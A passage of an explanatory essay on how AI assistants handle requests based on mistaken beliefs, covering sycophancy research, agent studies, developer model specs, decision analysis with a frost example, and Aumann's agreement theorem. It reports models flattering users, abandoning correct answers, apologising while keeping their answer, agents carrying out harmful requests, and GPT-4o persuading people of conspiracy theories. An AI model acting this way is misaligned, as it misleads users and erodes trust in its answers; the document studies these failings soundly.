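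The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. But they validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those still kept the original claim.

An apology is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its answer. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may not notice that the answer below it is the same as before, and could wrongly believe that it has changed.

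Models also referred the user to an outside authority in 28.3% of replies about advice, compared with 5.7% for facts and 3.0% for explanations. The figure reached 57.3% for health advice and 49.4% for legal advice, where there is an obvious professional to consult. A referral can leave the disagreement about the facts unresolved.

Models varied widely in how often they dropped a claim when challenged, from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to about 40% for DeepSeek's 7B model. A challenge phrased as a flat factual correction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 hold its claims more often than usual, but made the DeepSeek model hold them less often.

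The percentages for the original claims are rough because it is hard to tell when a model has softened its answer. Two human annotators, choosing from four labels, picked the same one only 69% of the time. They agreed more on whether the model had kept some version of its claim or given it up. Each conversation also contained only one challenge, which may partly explain why these models look firmer than those in the UNESCO study.

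### When the user is right

Holding firm is good only if the assistant's answer is correct. An assistant can also be wrong and override a user who knows better, and none of these experiments measures how often that happens. The UNESCO researchers challenged only correct answers, and in BASIS the user is always wrong. Alnasser and colleagues challenged answers whether or not they were correct, but about 96% of the answers to their factual questions were correct to begin with. GPT-5.2's 0.8% could therefore mean that it is good at recognising baseless objections, or that it ignores almost all objections.

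Whether an assistant should give way when users object depends partly on how often its first answers are right. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and users object to 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 90 mistaken objections and 60 correct ones. Always giving way would fix 60 errors but lose 90 right answers, so never giving way is better. If only 800 of the first answers were right, there would be 80 mistaken objections and 120 correct ones, and always giving way would be better. In both cases, an assistant that never gives way would get a perfect score on a test that starts only from right answers.

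There is some evidence that assistants also make the opposite error, failing to confirm something the user has right. In an example from Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-4o would not affirm a user's true belief about the 2024 Nobel Prize because its knowledge was out of date. The later version of their study also asked models to verify true statements, and the newer models confirmed 91.1% of them on average. This shows that an assistant would sometimes disagree with a correct user, but not how it would respond once the user explained why it was wrong.

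Alnasser and colleagues also describe a 2025 finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models can be overconfident in their first answer and still overreact when someone contradicts it. If so, the same assistant could be both too stubborn and too agreeable, ignoring a good reason to doubt itself in one conversation and dropping a correct answer for no good reason in the next.

### Training that rewards agreement

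Assistants may give way to a user's mistaken belief because training rewards agreement. Evaluators who share the belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it, and a reward model trained on their preferences will score agreement highly. Leona Verdadero, lead author of the UNESCO study, called it a design flaw that models are "incentivised to agree with their user" (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*).

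The UNESCO experiment can't confirm this, because it tested finished models without varying how developers had trained them. Alnasser and colleagues summarise better evidence from a 2024 study, in which Sharma and colleagues found that assistants trained on human feedback generally favoured agreeable answers over accurate ones, and traced this partly to biases in the human preferences used for training.

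The differences between models also fit this explanation. Alnasser and colleagues found that size alone did not predict which models gave way, which suggests that giving way is not simply a sign of low capability. Qwen2.5-7B dropped its claim in about 1.8% of replies, compared with 40% for the DeepSeek model of about the same size. This gap suggests that something in the training matters, though the two models differ in many other ways.

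In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot misled customers less when trained with hindsight than when trained on immediate ratings. But those customers were asking questions, not defending mistaken beliefs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what happens when a user pushes back.

### Treating the instruction as the whole task

Agreement is a less convincing explanation for the reinstalled package, because nobody has argued with the assistant. It may take the instruction as a complete description of what to do. The difference between the two BASIS settings is relevant here, because telling the models to work out what users believed helped, which suggests they were already able to do it.

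Ruan and colleagues tested whether any extra reasoning would help as much as telling the model to consider the user's beliefs and background. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step raised its solution score from 24.4 to only 26.0, while telling it to consider the user raised the score to 37.5. For Qwen3.8-27B, the corresponding scores were 19.6, 20.7 and 31.2. Both models seem to have used the step-by-step reasoning to work on the task as the user had described it.

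In another experiment, the researchers gave models the user's actual belief and background, which generally improved their solutions. Giving them a different user's belief and background made the solutions worse on average, so the benefit came from having the right information about the user and not just from a longer prompt.

Training can also help. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for identifying the user's belief and background as well as for its solution. With ten turns of history, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in each subject, including 9 points in cultural knowledge, which the training data did not include. Before training, the model accepted a developer's theory that wrong certificate paths were causing a database error, and suggested tidying up the paths. After training, it found that the error occurred because the program was not passing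 on its security settings.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. The study tested nine models on 90 tasks that a careful person would question. In one, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by setting permissions that would have let everyone read and alter them. On average, the agents set out to do what they should have questioned in 80.8% of tasks, and carried it out in 41.3%. They sometimes justified a harmful step only by noting that the user had asked for it, a pattern named "request-primacy" in the paper. Prompting the agents to consider the context or to reflect before acting reduced the problem but did not solve it.

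All nine models were from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably caused trouble, so the 80.8% does not estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. Some tasks involved a false belief, like the one about file permissions, but others involved missing details or harmful material that the user had not mentioned.

### Missing knowledge

An assistant can't correct a mistake that it shares. In the UNESCO study, the best models correctly answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The models averaged 33.8%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, when asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. They would give no useful correction to a user with a false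 belief about how two policies combine, however willing they were to disagree.

Global Issues also reports that average accuracy varied with the language of the question: 88.6% in English, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Two people with the same mistaken belief could therefore get different help depending on the language they ask in.

The assistant may also lack knowledge about the user. The package error looks the same whether the package is absent or in another environment, so an assistant that sees only the request has to guess which. This is probably why extra turns of history helped so much in BASIS, where GPT-5.6 Sol's solution score on personal preferences rose from 29.4 with no history to 71.0 after five turns.

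Missing knowledge may partly explain why models abandon correct answers. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses or weakly held, so even an objection that gave no reasons could be enough to change them. Asking each question several times before challenging the answer would help identify these cases, because a model that was guessing would often give different answers without anyone disagreeing with it.

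## Deciding what to do about a request that seems mistaken

Current assistants often follow a flawed instruction literally, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. An assistant that would have chosen differently from the person it is helping needs a better way to respond, and at first it doesn't know who is mistaken, or whether anyone is. It can find out in five steps:

1. State the goal it thinks the person has.
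2. Find the fact on which the choice turns, and work out at what point the choice would change.
3. Ask whether the person would choose differently if that fact were settled.
4. Check its own evidence about the fact.
5. Act on what it has learned.

An assistant should consider the person's goal first, because a choice can only look mistaken in relation to some goal. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. An assistant has good reason to suspect a mistake if it knows Ben hates anchovies, but no reason to if it knows nothing about his tastes.

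### The same instruction from two growers

Suppose the commercial grower tells the assistant to leave the sprinklers off tonight. The assistant puts the chance of frost at 25% and would have run them. It says it assumes the grower wants to keep the crop without wasting money, and the grower agrees. Protection costs 10 and a frozen crop costs 100, so running the sprinklers is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 10%. The assistant asks, "If the chance were 25%, would you want them on?" The grower says yes, but says the chance is nowhere near that high.

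The assistant and the grower disagree about the forecast, so the assistant should now check its own. Its 25% estimate comes from a weather station in the valley. If a thermometer among the trees has matched the station on recent clear nights, the assistant can tell the grower so and recommend protection again. If the thermometer has read two degrees higher every time, the assistant should lower its estimate, perhaps to 6%, and leave the sprinklers off. In that case, the grower was right, and the assistant would have missed this if it had tried to correct the grower without checking.

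The hobby grower gives the same instruction, but answers the question differently: "I'd still leave them off. It's only a few trees." A frozen crop costs this grower 20, so protection that costs 10 is worthwhile only if the chance of frost is above 50%. The assistant doesn't need to check whether its forecast should be 20% or 30%, because the decision is the same either way. It should leave the sprinklers off and correct its record of what the crop is worth to this grower. If it keeps mentioning every forecast above 10%, it will be nagging someone who already understood it.

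The assistant can take the fourth step before the third when it can check its evidence without bothering anyone. If a programmer asks it to reinstall a missing package, it should look for the package before asking questions.

### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take time, and people stop reading them if there are too many. A simple calculation shows when one is worth asking. Suppose the true chance of frost is 25%, and let q be the probability that the person giving the instruction is the commercial grower, who has the forecast wrong. Otherwise, the person is the hobby grower, who just cares less about the crop.

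Running the sprinklers costs 10. Without them, the expected loss is 25 for the commercial grower and 5 for the hobby grower. On average, the commercial grower therefore saves 15 by running them, while the hobby grower saves 5 by leaving them off. Asking a question costs k, and we assume for simplicity that the answer is always honest and leads to the right decision.

| What the assistant does | Avoidable loss, commercial grower | Avoidable loss, hobby grower | Expected avoidable loss |
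|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sprinklers off without asking | 15 | 0 | 15q |
| Runs them without asking | 0 | 5 | 5(1 − q) |
| Asks first | k | k | k |

If the two growers are equally likely, the expected loss is 7.5 from obeying without asking and 2.5 from running the sprinklers without asking. Asking is better than both because it has a loss of only 1. If there is only a 2% chance that the forecast is the problem, obeying has an expected loss of 0.3, so the assistant should obey without asking.

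At the other extreme, if q is 95%, running the sprinklers against the instruction has the lowest expected loss by the table's figures, just 0.25. But the table counts only crops and money, not the grower's interest in having instructions followed. If acting against an instruction adds even 1 to the loss, asking is at least as good as running the sprinklers for every value of q. So an assistant has a reason to ask even when it could probably guess the answer.

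The assistant's forecast may also be wrong. If the commercial grower accepts the assistant's 25% and buys protection, the purchase saves 15 if the assistant is right and wastes 5 if the grower's original 5% was right. If the assistant is 80% sure of its forecast, the expected gain from talking to this grower is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 5 = 11. With both growers equally likely, the average gain is 5.5, still well above the cost of the question. If the assistant is less than 25% sure, a grower who accepts its forecast will be worse off on average for having talked to it.

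These figures leave out anything the assistant could learn from the grower, such as the thermometer readings. Asking a question is therefore more useful than the calculation suggests, especially when the person knows the local conditions and the assistant doesn't.

### Choosing a response

Asking is only one of the things the assistant can do.

| Response | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Leave the sprinklers off | Little is at stake, or the person already knows the facts |
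| Comply and warn | Leave them off and report the new forecast | The person can still change the instruction in time |
| Ask | Find out whether a 25% chance would change the instruction | The cause is unclear, and a mistake would be costly or permanent |
| Offer an alternative | Suggest running them only if the orchard gets cold enough | One plan is acceptable under both sets of beliefs |
| Pursue the goal by other means | Switch to the Python environment that already has the package | The goal is clear, the change is easy to undo, and the person hasn't ruled it out |
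| Decline | Refuse to switch off a neighbour's frost alarm | The request can't work, or it would seriously harm someone else |

A warning and a question can contain the same information, but if nobody replies, the assistant goes ahead after a warning and waits after a question. A warning is less trouble for the hobby grower, who can ignore it. But one that arrives at three in the morning won't help a commercial grower who is asleep, so the assistant would have done better to ask at dinner.

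Waiting is sensible only if it keeps the person's options open, as it usually does before an assistant sends an email or deletes a file. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it (OpenAI, 2025). It tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. On a frosty night, however, waiting to turn on the sprinklers can let the buds freeze, and turning them on later won't revive them.

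An alternative can sometimes end the dispute without settling whose forecast is better. In the frost example, the grower and the assistant disagree about whether it will get cold, but they agree about what to do if it does. The assistant could propose watching the thermometer in the orchard and starting the sprinklers at an agreed temperature. The grower expects never to need them and the assistant expects to need them one night in four, but both can accept the rule. The rule works only if the thermometer gives enough warning and protection can start late.

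Pursuing the goal by other means is riskier, because the assistant is replacing the person's plan with its own. Switching the programmer's environment is probably fine if the assistant reports what it did, since the programmer asked for a reinstallation only to get the code running. Running the grower's sprinklers is different, even if the assistant is sure the grower wants to save the crop, because the grower has just considered that plan and rejected it.

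The best response also depends on how sure the assistant is about why the person made the request. If it knows that they have an outdated forecast, it can warn them. If it can't tell whether they have the wrong forecast or care less about the crop, a warning may not address their reason, and a question will be more useful. If it knows that they have the facts but value the result differently, it has no error to correct.

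### The smallest correction that makes a plan make sense

When the assistant does have something to explain, it must choose what to include. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed an answer for robots in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). A robot's plan may be best according to its own model of the world but look foolish to a person with a different model. The proposed explanation is a set of changes to the person's model that makes the plan best there too. The program lists the differences between the two models and looks for the smallest such set.

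Suppose the grower and the assistant differ on three points.

| | Grower believes | Assistant believes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of frost | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that sprinklers save the crop in a frost | 100% | 30% |
| Cost of running them | 10 | 6 |

The grower expects the sprinklers to save 5 and cost 10. The assistant expects them to save 0.25 × 0.3 × 100 = 7.5 and cost 6, so it recommends them. If the assistant corrects only the price, the grower would still expect to pay 6 to save 5. If it corrects only the sprinklers' reliability, they would look even worse to the grower. If it corrects only the forecast, the grower would expect them to save 25 and cost 10. Correcting the forecast is therefore the smallest explanation that would make the sprinklers look worthwhile to the grower.

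This explanation is also fragile. If the grower then hears that the sprinklers usually fail, their expected saving falls to 7.5, below the believed cost of 10, and the plan looks foolish again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation, which no further correction can overturn. Here, it consists of the forecast and the price, because a grower who knows both will still favour the sprinklers after learning how unreliable they are.

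But the grower might reasonably want to know about the reliability anyway. With all three corrections, the plan gains only 1.5, while a grower who has heard only about the forecast and the price thinks it gains 19. The shortest explanation is good for showing why a robot is doing something odd. When the decision belongs to the person, the assistant should also mention true facts that count against its plan.

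Model reconciliation in this form makes two strong assumptions. The robot must know what the person believes, and its own model must be right. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, relax both. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. It has no full model of its user's beliefs. The user asks something like "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", and a language model compares the question with the robot's records in four stages:

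1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all? It doesn't know what a pineapple is, for example.
2. Can it in fact do what the user asked? If so, there was no real disagreement.
3. Has it located the object in the room? It may know about mugs but not have seen the purple one.
4. Is something blocking the action? It can't pour from a thermos flask until it believes it is holding the flask.

If the robot finds nothing blocking the action at the last stage, it tells the user that it has not learned to perform it.

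The user can accept the explanation or dispute it. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its record. If the robot hasn't seen a mug, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user can drive the arm to the mug to show where it is. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or a new skill may still take an expert.

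This lets the person and the machine correct each other, as the five-step procedure also requires. The robot adopts the user's claim about the drawer, so it relies on the user being right, which is usually safe when the user is looking at the drawer. A grower can't see tomorrow morning's temperature, so an assistant should weigh the grower's 5% estimate as evidence rather than simply adopt it.

### Leaving harmless mistakes alone

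People have many false beliefs that don't affect what they are doing. In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) propose that a household robot should stay silent about a false belief until the belief blocks the person's task. In their example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot notices but does nothing while the mistake is harmless. When David looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him.

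They tested this rule in simulated homes, where the robot had to judge whether and when to help as events unfolded. Their system, which keeps separate records of what is true and what each person believes, achieved a precise intervention rate of 36.6% and a task accuracy of 14.4%. Models that responded directly to what they saw reached at most about 12% and 4%. Keeping separate records seems to help, but even the better system was far from ready for use in a real home.

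The rule prevents a lot of pointless correction. When a grower and an assistant both want the sprinklers on, the assistant doesn't need to argue about the exact chance of frost.

It works less well for mistakes that nobody runs into until it is too late. David finds out about the apple after a short search, but the commercial grower's 5% doesn't interrupt anything. The grower goes to bed and finds the buds dead in the morning. To cover this case, the assistant has to predict whether the belief will stop the person from reaching their goal, even if it isn't getting in the way of what they are doing now. That prediction may be wrong.

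### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have written rules for these situations. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

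The updated Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The Spec tells the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. For instance, the model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

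That last rule covers a point that was less clear in the 2025 version. OpenAI then told models that an instruction "suspected to be mistaken" did not apply, and that they should typically ignore instructions that did not apply. On its own, that sentence could excuse an assistant for running the sprinklers because it suspected the grower had the wrong forecast. Under the 2026 text, the assistant may tell the grower about the forecast and predict that the grower will change their mind, but it still has to wait for them to do so. An August 2026 update had also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

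OpenAI explained its reason for this deference in March 2026. It wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to choose which instructions to obey, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI accepts that deferring will sometimes lead to results that some people disagree with.

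Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes what a person is asking for now from the deeper goal behind it. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. It should not assume too much about what people "really" want, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should still try to fix it the user's way. If someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, the constitution says Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice.

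Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character. But both documents support telling the commercial grower the forecast clearly, then leaving the sprinklers off if the grower still wants them off.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that nobody would dispute, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since it can wait until morning and asking about it takes a few seconds. A harder case would be a grower who gave the instruction before the forecast changed, can't be reached, and will lose the crop in two hours. These documents describe the behaviour their developers are aiming for. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully behave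 this way.

### The smoker who misjudges the risk

Developers instruct models to respect a person's decisions and also to serve the person's deeper goals. These instructions can conflict when a decision rests on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx considers someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe that smoking hardly affects their health, and asks whether an AI should help them smoke, as they want, or help them not to smoke, as they would want if they knew the facts.

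The case for serving the informed preference starts from why people want things. De Font-Reaulx treats the value of an outcome as its worth in itself plus the effect the person expects it to have on other things they care about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smoker values the enjoyment of smoking at 10 and a serious illness at −100. The smoker thinks smoking raises the chance of illness by 1 percentage point, so it seems to be worth 10 − 1 = 9. If it actually raises the chance by 20 points, it is worth 10 − 20 = −10 by the smoker's own standards, and an assistant that orders the cigarettes is acting on the smoker's mistake about the risk.

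A second smoker knows the real risk and values the enjoyment of smoking at 30. Subtracting 20 for the risk leaves 10, so this person's informed preference is to keep smoking. Informed preferences can therefore differ from what the assistant considers healthy.

The argument supports telling the first smoker about the risk. It doesn't obviously support refusing to order the cigarettes, let alone secretly ordering nicotine-free ones. If the smoker hears the figures and believes them, their actual preference becomes an informed one, and the assistant no longer has to choose between the two.

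The procedure's test can fail when someone is addicted. A smoker may learn the risk, sincerely want to stop, and still ask for cigarettes. The unchanged request would then look like proof that the smoker values smoking enough to accept the risk. Besides checking that the smoker accepts the facts, the assistant would need to ask whether they want help stopping.

### Would the informed person still be you?

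Some philosophers have used a much stronger version of the idea, in which what is good for someone is what they would want if they were fully informed. David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could have all the information. To compare possible lives, the informed person would have to know what each one is like to live. But living one life can make it impossible to appreciate another. Someone who has experienced modern city life can't know what life is like for an Amish person who has never known anything else. If the informed person forgets each life before trying the next, it is hard to see how they could compare them.

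Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that becoming fully informed would change a person's character and concerns, perhaps so much that the informed version would seem like a stranger. It isn't clear why the actual person should care what this stranger wants.

Peter Railton had offered a partial answer in *Moral Realism* (1986). The informed self acts as an adviser, and what counts is what the adviser would want the actual person to want in their actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a better-informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids. This deals with cases where the informed self has different needs, since the adviser can recommend fluids without being thirsty, but it doesn't answer Rosati's worry that the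 adviser may have different concerns altogether.

An assistant can avoid most of the difficulty by requiring much less than full information. Lonnie needs one fact about milk and the grower needs a forecast, but neither has to experience every possible life. Learning that the chance of frost is 25% doesn't make the grower a different person.

The smoker is somewhere in between. An assistant can easily give a statistic about illness, but the statistic doesn't convey what it is like to struggle for breath every day, which is also relevant. A person who had felt this might become frightened of every risk, which would raise Rosati's question again. An assistant that predicts what the smoker would want after such an experience is guessing about a hypothetical person, and nobody can check the guess.

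### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good without their consent. An assistant seems to do this when it overrides a person's instructions to do what they would want if they were better informed. Defenders of the assistant can reply that a person who acts on a false belief isn't getting what they chose. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, Mill thought a bystander could pull them back without truly violating their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river.

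Mill severely limits the argument in his next sentence. If the bridge is merely dangerous, only the person crossing it can judge whether the risk is worth taking. Mill concluded that others should warn them but not stop them by force, with exceptions such as children and people who are delirious.

By this standard, the assistant should warn the smoker and the commercial grower, because neither the illness nor the frost is certain. The bridge argument would apply only if the harm were practically certain, the person didn't know about it and there was no time to tell them. Most conversations with an assistant leave plenty of time for a warning, because the person is already there.

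An assistant should also be cautious because almost any difference in values can be redescribed as ignorance. If it disapproves of smoking, it could say of the second smoker, who knows the risk, that anyone who *really* understood it would stop. It could repeat this after every refusal, and nothing the smoker did would count as evidence against it. To guard against this, the assistant can name the fact it thinks the smoker is missing before the conversation, and say what answer would show that ignorance isn't the cause. If the second smoker describes the risk accurately and still wants cigarettes, the assistant should stop looking for a missing fact.

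This doesn't oblige an assistant to help with everything. It may decline to take part, as a friend might, while leaving the person free to act alone. Declining is closer to interference when the person has no practical way to act without the assistant, such as when only the assistant can operate the sprinklers.

### Correcting people is persuading them

Warning someone leaves the decision to them, but it isn't always safe, because a persuasive assistant can also change their mind for the worse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In three experiments, 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory.

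When a version of the model without its usual safeguards argued for conspiracy theories, it raised people's belief in them about as much as it lowered that belief when it argued against them. The standard version had very similar effects. People also rated the model more positively when it promoted a conspiracy theory, and their trust in AI rose more.

The researchers had instructed the model to mislead people. A grower's assistant presumably wouldn't try to do that, but one with a bad forecast could still mislead growers while trying to help. The experiments suggest that persuading someone is poor evidence that the assistant was right. If an assistant treated every grower it persuaded as confirmation of its forecast, it would become more confident without learning anything about the weather.

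More encouragingly, a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed their effect, and telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories. Requiring accuracy seems to give true beliefs an advantage over false ones, at least when the false ones need false claims to support them.

Accuracy protects people less when someone can mislead them by choosing which true facts to mention. In the example with three disagreements, the assistant could persuade the grower by giving only the forecast, without saying anything false. Asking what the grower knows before making its case would help, because the grower's answer afterwards may only reflect how persuasive the assistant was. The assistant should also give the source of its forecast so the grower can check it, and mention that the sprinklers work only 30% of the time, even though this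 makes the grower less likely to turn them on.

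## Why a shared goal and open discussion may not end the disagreement

A grower and an assistant who both want to save the crop may still disagree after a long and honest discussion. A theorem from 1976 supports the expectation that they will eventually agree, but only if they have a lot in common before they start talking.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and reveal none of it.

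Aumann gives a small example with four equally likely states. In the version here, the states are four kinds of night, and frost comes only on kinds A and D.

| Kind of night | Frost | What the grower can tell | What the assistant can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | It is A or B | It is not D |
| B | No | It is A or B | It is not D |
| C | No | It is C or D | It is not D |
| D | Yes | It is C or D | It is D |

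Tonight is an A night. The grower puts the chance of frost at 1/2 and the assistant puts it at 1/3. They take turns to state their probabilities:

1. The grower says 1/2. The grower would have said this on any night, so the assistant learns nothing.
2. The assistant says 1/3. This rules out D, but the grower already knew it wasn't D.
3. The grower says 1/2 again. On a C night, the grower would have worked out from the assistant's answer that it was C, and would now say 0. The assistant can therefore rule out C, which leaves A and B, and its probability rises to 1/2.

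Before they spoke, each could work out the other's number, and they still disagreed. But their numbers were not yet common knowledge. The assistant couldn't be sure that the grower knew its number, because on a C night the grower would have thought D possible.

The proof starts from all the nights that remain possible given what is common knowledge. The grower's information divides these nights into groups, and the grower's probability of frost must be the same in every group, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. That number is therefore also the probability of frost over all these nights together. The same reasoning applies to the assistant's number. Since both numbers are the probability of frost over the same nights, calculated from the same prior, they must be equal.

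In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson shows how much this differs from ordinary conversation. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If they have a common prior and reason perfectly, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't expect him to move only part of the way toward her estimate.

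### What the theorem requires

A person and an AI could fail to meet the theorem's conditions in several ways:

- They may have different priors.
- One of them may reason badly, or suspect that the other does. Aumann mentions the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described.
- They may not say what they really think, or may not trust each other to.
- They may not know what the other could have observed. The assistant learned something from the grower's second answer only because it knew what the grower would have said on a C night.
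- They may not describe the world using the same set of possibilities.

Current assistants also often abandon correct answers when a user objects. If the assistant drops its estimate from 25% to 5% as soon as the grower complains, the two now give the same number, but the grower has learned nothing about the weather. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people change their minds only because of what they learn.

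### How long agreement takes

Even ideal reasoners might need too long a conversation. Aaronson suspected this would explain why honest people disagree, but found that the conversation can be fairly short. Two parties with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages on the order of

1/(δ · ε²)

To agree to within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, they need on the order of 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages, however much each knows. A message can be as short as two bits.

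The calculations are much harder. Aaronson's method for reasoners with limited computing power takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and in this example 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion. Aaronson calls the method impractical but expects improvements, and concludes that complexity is not the main barrier to agreement. That makes differences in priors a more likely explanation for disagreement.

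Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose frost comes if exactly one of two sensors reads high, and not otherwise, and each sensor is equally likely to read high or low whatever the other reads. The grower sees one sensor and the assistant sees the other. Both put the chance of frost at 50%, so they agree immediately, although they could be certain if they combined their readings. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement does bring accuracy under a condition called "rectangle substitutes", which roughly means that each party's evidence is less useful to someone who already has the other's. The sensors don't meet this condition, because each reading is useless without the other.

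*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a record of past cases. Each day, a person and a model take turns making predictions, then learn the outcome. Each party's predictions must be calibrated given the other's previous prediction. For example, across all the nights when the assistant said 25% and the grower then answered 10%, frost should come 10% of the time. If both parties do this over enough days, they agree to within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a share δ of days, and their final predictions are more accurate on average than either party's first ones.

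They can also name the action they think best, which may be easier for a grower than giving probabilities. The limit is then 1/(δε) rounds, where ε now measures how much worse each thinks the other's choice is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ and ε are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds. The guarantee depends on the standard of success, though. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies a similar exchange of recommended actions but compares results by ratio, and finds that the exchange can take arbitrarily many bits even in problems that need little communication.

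This approach works well for frost because the grower and the assistant find out every morning whose prediction was closer. It would help much less with a decision to replant the whole orchard, which a grower makes once or twice in a lifetime.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, also drops the common prior and allows for many parties and objectives. The parties exchange messages until a single prior could account for all their remaining beliefs, then continue much as in Aaronson's method. For N parties, M objectives and D possible states of the world, the number of messages is at most on the order of

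M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²)

The D in this formula can be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no facts about an orchard give about a billion possible states, so for one grower, one assistant and one objective, the first term is over four billion. This is an upper limit, and many conversations would be shorter. But Nayebi also proves that for one natural class of methods, the worst-case length of the conversation grows with the number of states multiplied by the distance between the priors. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), suggests that training on human data may bring an AI's priors close to people's, which would shorten the conversation.

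All these methods rely on the parties having something left to learn from each other or from outcomes. A grower and an assistant who have already shared all their evidence could still disagree tonight because they started from different priors.

### Is it reasonable to have different priors?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of errors. Defenders of differing priors can also quote Harsanyi, who wrote in 1967 that two equally intelligent people with the same information "may very well assign different subjective probabilities" to the same events.

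The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* argues for common priors by asking where priors come from. If you learned that someone had put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random, you would probably want to change it back, so a prior's origin matters. To keep your own prior when someone else's differs, you would have to believe that the process that produced yours was connected to the truth in a way that theirs wasn't. That is hard to believe if both priors came from chance differences in genes and upbringing.

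The argument is less decisive for a grower and an AI, because their priors come from very different sources and each might have reason to trust their own. The grower's may be based on thirty years of working one piece of land, and the AI's on records of thousands of orchards. They can discuss which is the better guide to this orchard, but they may disagree about that too.

### Firms whose members want the same thing

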